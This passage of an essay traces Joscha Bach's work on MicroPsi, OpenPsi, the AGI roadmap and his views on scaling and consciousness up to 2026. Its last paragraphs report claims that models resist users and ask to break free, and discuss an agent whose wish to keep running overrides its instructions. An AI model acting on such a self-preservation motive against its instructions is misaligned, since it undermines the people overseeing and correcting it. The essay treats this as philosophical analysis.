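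Schaat, Doblhammer and Dietrich (2014), in *A Multi-level Model of Motivations and Valuations for Cognitive Agents*, named MicroPsi as one of only a few architectures that also dealt with motivation, while established ones such as ACT-R concentrated on "higher" functions. Bach extended this work to personality in *Functional Modeling of Personality Properties Based on Motivational Traits* (2012), where he proposed that traits such as those in the standard five-factor model come mostly from differences in motivation. An agent with a strong demand for affiliation, for example, might behave like an extravert. In *Modeling Motivation in MicroPsi 2*, a 2015 paper for the AGI conference in Berlin, he again said the model could account for personality traits. Researchers can compare such claims with data about real people, but a model with this many adjustable settings can fit many different data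 sets.

### OpenPsi

Goertzel's team at first saw MicroPsi as incompatible with OpenCog in major respects. In the volume that Schmidhuber and colleagues edited, Zhenhua Cai of Xiamen University, Goertzel and Nil Geisweiller wrote that closer study and long conversations with Bach changed their minds. They considered Dörner's original program a somewhat "toy" system and MicroPsi a serious software implementation of his theory. They rebuilt MicroPsi's approach to motivation and emotion inside OpenCog and named the result OpenPsi.

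OpenCog keeps its knowledge in a shared network, the Atomspace, on which several very different programs work. One draws uncertain conclusions by probabilistic logic, another evolves small programs, and another distributes attention as if it were money. Goertzel hoped for "cognitive synergy": when one program gets stuck, OpenCog can often convert the knowledge involved into a form that another program can use. This was his answer to the problem of combinatorial explosions that he had raised in Memphis. Knowledge about how to act takes the form

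*Context* ∧ *Procedure* → *Goal* ⟨*p*⟩,

which means that carrying out the procedure in this context should achieve the goal with certainty *p*.

OpenPsi supplies the goals. Cai and his co-authors described an agent with a standing goal of getting rewards from its teachers. When this goal becomes urgent, it receives more of the attention money and can pass some to a more specific goal, such as getting a reward from a teacher called Bob. That goal may in turn pass some to the goal of building something interesting with blocks. If the environment already provides enough of something, such as novelty, the corresponding goal gets no attention money.

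The team left out much of the rest of MicroPsi, including its method of perception and its planner. The planner is a simple hill-climber, which repeatedly takes whichever step seems to bring the goal closer. Psi theory includes the hypothesis that most real-life planning is fairly simple once an organism has the right perceptions and goals. OpenCog plans with its probabilistic logic, which has no direct counterpart in MicroPsi. Cai and his co-authors thought the deepest difference between the designs was how their parts work together. MicroPsi's very simple learning methods all suit the same kind of network, so they combine fairly naturally. OpenCog's methods are more sophisticated and more varied, and its builders have to engineer ways for them to work together. MicroPsi's unity is therefore an advantage, though it may be partly a result of having less to coordinate.

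OpenPsi controlled a virtual dog in a game world, and the team was planning to use it in a humanoid robot. Their impression was that it was easier to give agents realistic-seeming motives and emotions with OpenPsi than with their older system of rules. They explained that OpenPsi's own contribution was hard to evaluate, because the intelligence of the whole agent is what matters and is easier to measure. So testing the parts together, as Bach wanted, can make it very hard to tell which part is responsible for the result. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026) adapts OpenPsi to agents that act mainly through conversation, with demands such as competence, affiliation and the reduction of uncertainty.

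The collaboration raises a problem for the claim that AGI research must build whole architectures. Cai and his co-authors pointed out that the basic dynamics of motivation in Psi theory do not depend on how a system stores its knowledge. Bach seems to have agreed, since he wrote in 2011 that he was working on transferring his motivational model to other architectures. If a motivational system can move to a different memory and different learning methods, then people can develop at least one part of a mind separately. Bach could reply that Dörner arrived at this system only by trying to describe a whole mind, and that specialists in logic or planning had not produced it.

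### The roadmap

Bach and Goertzel also worked together on how to measure progress. They and ten others wrote *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel et al., 2012), a roadmap that grew out of a workshop at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, in October 2009. The roadmap adopted the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson's goal of building systems that can learn to do any of the thousands of jobs that people do. It described the lack of a common framework for comparing results as the greatest obstacle apart from the technical problems.

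The roadmap slightly changed a list of requirements from John Laird and Robert Wray, who had asked for an architecture with a fixed structure for all tasks. It allowed the structure to change, provided that the agent made the changes itself, without a programmer. This allowed for Thórisson's self-organising systems as well as MicroPsi. The roadmap also included a table of 14 areas of competence, from perception and memory to motivation, emotion and social interaction, so that nobody would choose only the tasks that suited a particular test environment.

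They proposed seven scenarios for testing. In one, a system would have to learn many different video games, including some its developers had never seen. It would get only the picture, the sound and the controls, and the score would act as pleasure or pain. They warned that even Pong might be too hard as a first game. Another scenario was a preschool for a robot or a virtual agent, with areas for blocks, conversation, ball games and acting. In a third, a system would work through the school reading curriculum and take the same tests as the children. This involves more than language, since much of the story in an early reader is in the pictures, and older pupils also have to judge the author's purpose and fairness.

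The video-game scenario deals fairly well with Bach's objection to benchmarks with fixed tasks, because a program written for one game would do badly at the next. But the roadmap did not settle his argument with the rest of the field. Adams and colleagues could not choose an order in which systems should acquire the competences, because any fixed order would have favoured one camp of researchers. Those in developmental robotics and deep learning often wanted to begin with perception and movement, while those who favoured logic often wanted to begin with language and inference. The roadmap also allowed stand-ins for unsolved abilities such as vision, and in some scenarios the stand-in could be a person.

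These were sensible compromises for a divided community, but they let each group go on working on its preferred part. The authors repeated Laird and Wray's warning that an architecture that meets some of the requirements may not be extendable to the others. This is probably the paper's best argument for working on the whole from the start, but the authors left individual research groups to deal with it.

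### Bach as an organiser

By 2012 Bach was helping to run the conferences. With Goertzel and Iklé, he edited *Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), the proceedings of the fifth meeting, held in Oxford that December. He also sat on the programme committee, which he had not done in 2008. The conference accepted 34 of 80 submissions. By then other people were writing about his subject too. Wang contributed a paper on managing motivation in AGI systems, and Serge Thill and Robert Lowe wrote one on what emotion contributes to intelligence.

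Bach taught a tutorial on MicroPsi in August 2014, according to the AGI Conference's *Schedule* (2013). Other tutorials covered OpenCog and Paul Rosenbloom's Sigma architecture. Another session on roadmapping took place on the afternoon of Bach's tutorial, almost five years after Knoxville.

Bach then chaired a special session on AGI and cognitive science, where Thórisson, Vadim Bulitko and Glenn Gunzelmann also spoke. Bach's talk was called "Artificial General Intelligence as a Foundational Discipline in Cognitive Science". He had put forward a similar idea in 2011, when he suggested that AGI might be "cybernetic psychology" and that it relates to ordinary psychology as the study of flight does to ornithology. Yoshua Bengio, a leading deep learning researcher, had given the conference's first keynote two days earlier.

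## General-purpose learning systems and Bach's position, 2016–2026

Bengio's field, deep learning, trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. In 2014 it was one approach among many at the AGI conference. By 2026 it had produced systems that hold conversations, write software and plan, although nobody had designed separate components for most of these abilities. This is the hardest test of Bach's argument so far, because he warned in 2008 that planning and language would be difficult to achieve with such networks.

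### What AI still lacked in 2016

In *Joscha Bach on remaining steps to human-level AI*, Grace (2016) summarised a conversation from the year before. Bach thought researchers would have to understand both mental representations and the overall architecture of a mind. He estimated that 12 to 200 regularities comparable to backpropagation were still missing. Backpropagation calculates how much each connection in a neural network contributed to an error, so that training can adjust all of them.

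Bach based this estimate partly on the complexity of the genome. The human genome has about three billion letters of four kinds, or roughly 750 megabytes for the entire body. Whatever evolution built into the brain has to fit into part of that, so the number of separate mechanisms is limited, and the brain must learn the rest.

Nobody has said what counts as one regularity, so the estimate is hard to check. If 200 discoveries on the scale of backpropagation were missing in 2016, machines should still be far from human-level work, but if only a dozen were missing, a few good ideas could have taken the field much of the way. The transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, was surely one such idea. Progress since then fits the low end of the range much better.

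Bach also thought people were more than "reinforcement learning on computronium", meaning reward-driven learners running on ideal computing material. He attributed the most interesting facets of mind and motivation to our primate heritage. That may well be true of people, but it doesn't show that a capable machine needs the same heritage. He also expected AI funding to stay colossal and thought forecasts should take this into account, and he was clearly right. Much of the money then went into training larger networks, which helped the approach he doubted.

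### The exchange with Wang

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang defined intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Such a system has limited memory and computing power, must often act before it has worked everything out, and meets situations its designers didn't foresee. A program that sorts a list has all the knowledge and time it needs, so it isn't intelligent by this definition. Somebody who has just moved to a foreign city and needs a doctor has to find one without enough knowledge or time.

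Monett, Lewis and colleagues (2020) published commentaries on the definition, together with Wang's response, in *Special Issue "On Defining Artificial Intelligence"*. The contributors included Laird, Thórisson, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Bach, who called his commentary "When Artificial Intelligence Becomes General Enough to Understand Itself". In *What makes an intelligent system generally intelligent?*, Bach (2020) started by considering ascribing a degree of intelligence to any system that can make models, and asked what would then make a system generally intelligent. He also asked whether general intelligence exists, given that many functions can't be learned.

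The worry about unlearnable functions is serious. Suppose a learner has to predict a yes or no from ten other yes-or-no facts. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible cases. If the learner has seen 1,000 of them, there are still 2²⁴, or almost 17 million, ways to fill in the other 24, all consistent with what it has seen. It can prefer one only by assuming that the world has some kind of pattern. A learner can therefore be general only for worlds that suit its assumptions. An architecture is one way to build in such assumptions, and Bach's work on MicroPsi can be understood as a bet that the right ones are fairly detailed.

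Wang's and Bach's definitions differ on systems that have stopped learning. A network trained to forecast the weather and then frozen still contains a model, but it no longer adapts. In *EP 334 Worldviews*, a later conversation with Rutt, Bach called intelligence "the ability to make models, typically in the service of control". He then came closer to Wang's definition, pointing out that a Waymo learns in batches from recorded data and acquires no new skills while it drives. One could argue, as the AI researcher François Chollet does, that merely using a skill isn't intelligent. By that argument, a chess computer would be no more intelligent than a toaster.

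### Scaling and the master algorithm

Bach gave his fullest account of language models in 2024 on Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast. According to the scaling hypothesis, a system improves fairly predictably when trained with more computing power and data. Bach contrasted this with the older search for a master algorithm, which would improve itself and learn everything else once somebody implemented it. He doubted that people get much better at thinking by reading more, and suspected that a sparser kind of intelligence could get started with far less data.

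Bach expected AGI to be "a different algorithm than a transformer". One of his reasons was that nobody discovered the transformer by using a transformer in their head to construct another. This isn't a very good reason, because evolution produced the brain without having a brain. We can infer little about what a design can do from how it came about.

Bach said that he might be wrong about scaling, and that nobody had shown transformers to be insufficient. He also took seriously what he called the universality hypothesis, that any sufficiently general learner may arrive at an equivalent model if it has enough data and computing power. Researchers have found that vision networks with different designs learn many of the same features, and that their organisation resembles that of the visual cortex. Bach went so far as to say that if someone trained a system for long enough on all your inputs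 and outputs, "you will wake up in it".

This is partly right. A program can memorise every product of two numbers below a thousand, but as the numbers get larger, learning to multiply takes fewer resources than memorising the answers. Varied data may similarly push a network towards learning the procedures that produced the data. But a system that gives the right answers can still have memorised a great deal. Bach said in the same conversation that a machine could behave like a human on all levels without being conscious. If so, a machine that behaves like a human doesn't necessarily have a mind like ours, and the claim about waking up needs further argument.

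The universality hypothesis would also change the implications of Bach's 2008 advice. If a general learner can discover how a mind is organised, the mind may be as interconnected as Bach thought without anyone having to design the connections. The master algorithm he talks about is also closer to Wang's single process with many features than to a set of components whose builders decide how they fit together.

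Goertzel has been firmer than Bach about language models. Invezz's *AGI-26 brings top researchers together to debate future of AI* (2026) attributes to him the view that scaling them up will not lead to full human-level AGI. Bach too expects that something else will be needed, but he leaves open that scaling might suffice. They also seem to favor different alternatives. Goertzel built OpenCog around several methods that help one another, whereas in 2024 Bach hoped for one algorithm that could produce the rest.

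### The turn to consciousness

Bach continued to speak at the AGI conferences while his subject changed. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ben Goertzel* (2020), Fridman recommended Bach's talk at that year's virtual meeting. At AGI-24 in Seattle, Bach gave the keynote "Cyberanimism". According to MLST, a podcast that filmed the conference, he suggested that nature might be full of self-organising software agents, a little like the spirits of ancient belief systems, and that consciousness could be software running on the brain.

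Bach was a keynote speaker again at AGI-25 in Reykjavik in August 2025, where the conference listed him as executive director of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness. The organisers advertised him on the AGI Society's *Events* page for AGI-26, scheduled for 27 to 30 July 2026 in San Francisco, but this doesn't establish that he spoke.

Bach had explained on Manifold why he favored a separate institute. People at the AI companies wanted to study machine consciousness, he said, but their employers had political and business reasons to avoid it. He regarded this research as a cultural and philosophical project with ethical consequences that a company selling a product would not want.

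Bach's theory treats consciousness as part of how a brain learns. Billions of neurons, grouped into regions that each model part of the world, must settle on one consistent picture. When a ventriloquist's voice comes from one place and the dummy's lips move in another, you usually experience a single speaker. Bach compared this to a blockchain, where many computers must agree on which wallet holds each token. He told Rutt that it would be very hard to hardwire a cat to behave coherently, so the simplest explanation of a cat's behaviour is that it uses a mechanism like ours. A Waymo car doesn't need such a mechanism, because its training makes its model consistent in another way.

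This last point makes the institute's work less relevant to AGI than it may seem. If training can do for a machine what consciousness does for a cat, a capable machine need not be conscious. Bach could still be right that the brain's method learns from much less data, though nobody has yet shown this. If he is, a machine that used the method would be valuable even to people with no interest in machine consciousness.

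SingularityNET and the AGI Society also interviewed him for the series AGI Unbound. According to their description in Lifeboat Foundation's *AGI Unbound with Joscha Bach*, he contrasts today's "idiot-savant" AI with developmental intelligence. A child has fewer skills than a language model but keeps acquiring them, and each makes the next easier to learn. In notes to another interview, *Joscha Bach on artificial general intelligence and deep learning*, Verschure lists what Bach thought deep learning had not solved: grounding, abduction (finding the best explanation for what one observes) and epistemic autonomy (roughly, the ability to direct one's own search for knowledge).

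In a report for MIT, the law firm Goodwin Procter (2020) found that the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein gave $300,000 in 2013 and 2014 to support Bach's research at the MIT Media Lab. Emails between Epstein and Bach became public in November 2025. The Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* reported in 2026 that the company Liquid AI then ended its collaboration with Bach.

### The case that scaling did the job

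After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society, which runs the conferences, responded with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), which compares Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a system can operate a computer. OpenAI also announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to the company, a stronger internal model generated the proof, and Astra then helped to formalise and verify it.

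Astra also did well on ARC-AGI-3, where a system explores unfamiliar environments without instructions and must infer the goal. The test is close to the video-game scenario in the roadmap that Bach and Goertzel helped write. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human baseline on 96% of the levels. Its training took an enormous amount of data, but once trained it could work out a new environment quickly, which a store of finished skills could not do.

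None of these tests required a robot, so Bach's earlier advice to researchers not to wait for robot bodies has held up fairly well.

Bach's position on emergence held up less well. Distributed systems did turn out to be capable of planning and language at a very high level. The companies that trained them had also done much of what he called methodologism, since they had a favourite method and kept finding out what else it could do.

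Training also suggests why the interdependence of mental functions didn't stop them. Suppose some connections in a network, *m*, mostly store knowledge and others, *p*, mostly plan. (Real networks have no such clean division.) Training reduces a single error, *L*(*m*, *p*), and at each step it changes *m* by an amount proportional to

−∂*L*/∂*m*, evaluated at the current *m* and *p*.

Each change to the memory therefore depends on the planner's current state, and vice versa. The two adapt to each other from the beginning, unlike parts from separate laboratories. Even if Bach is right that the functions of a mind depend on one another, it doesn't follow that a designer has to work out how they fit together.

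Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports a 2026 commentary in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who concluded that the result is already general intelligence by reasonable standards. The AGI Society was more careful, noting that there is no generally accepted test for AGI and that Astra can't necessarily do everything that several systems can do between them.

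### Memory, tools and control

One could reply on Bach's behalf that the systems doing this work are more than a trained network. In a typical agent, an ordinary program sends the model a task and a record of earlier steps. The model proposes an action, such as running some code or searching a file. The program carries it out, adds the result to the record and sends the updated record back to the model. It may also store notes for later or have a second model check the work. The agent therefore has a memory, ways to act and a control loop, which are among the lasting parts that a cognitive architecture specifies.

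The ARC-AGI-3 results show how much the program around a model can matter. AGI Society reports that the same model, Astra, scored 62.7% with the standard program connecting it to the games and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning state between requests. Anyone who judged the model by the lower score would have seriously underestimated the system it could be part of, much as Bach would have predicted.

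I wouldn't call this a vindication of whole architectures, however, because the addition was so small.

The program preserved reasoning that the model had already done, and writing it required no theory of the mind. The trained network still did the planning and most of the work of interpreting the games. Psi theory specifies far more than a program of this kind. Present agents support the modest claim that a model needs some organisation around it, but it would take much stronger evidence to show that AGI research must begin with a design for a whole mind.

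Bach has a stronger case against the frozen network. An agent can keep notes about last week's mistakes, but reading a note isn't the same as having become better at the task. If its builders have to retrain it before it improves, it lacks the continuous learning that Bach found missing in the Waymo. Astra's quick progress in new environments weakens this objection but doesn't remove it, because the network itself may not have changed by the end of the game.

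### Motives of their own

The other reply is that these systems don't choose their own goals. People usually give an agent its task, and although Astra had to discover the goals in ARC-AGI-3, the games' designers had set them. Under Bach's 2008 definition of general intelligence, a system that pursues only other people's goals does not qualify, however many theorems it proves. One reader of Daily Nous made a similar objection to the *Nature* commentary.

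Bach still holds that motivation is central to how people think. He told Rutt that it can't be reduced to a single drive, and gave the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle as an example of such a reduction. The principle is, very roughly, that living things act to minimise surprise. Bach said that getting a cup of coffee or finding a life partner might matter more to him, and that his particular needs and body explain his behaviour better than any such general principle. This is a good argument about human beings, but it doesn't show that a machine needs several drives to do mathematics or run a company's accounts, and many people would prefer a machine with none.

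Bach's test for AGI is also easier to separate from motivation than his 2008 definition was. On Manifold he said that a true Turing test would require an AGI to explain how AGI works, which a system without motivation might be able to do. But nobody could judge the answer with much confidence, because researchers don't agree on the explanation.

It isn't obvious that current models lack motives. According to the abstract for the Festival der Zukunft talk *Are AIs already conscious?* (2025), models sometimes resist their users, appear distressed and ask to break free. Bach has given a reason for caution about such reports. A Google language model told the engineer Blake Lemoine that it meditated for hours and described how it perceived the room, though it could not perceive a room and had no sense of hours passing. If it made up those claims, it may also have made up the other things it told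 him.

But a functionalist can't dismiss every such case as imitation. If a wish to keep running changed what an agent noticed, lasted from one task to the next and sometimes overrode its instructions, it would function as a motive, even if the agent had picked it up from human writing. A chatbot's complaint that disappears with the conversation barely functions as one. An agent with a lasting memory could be harder to dismiss, and it would have acquired its motive without anyone designing a motivational system.
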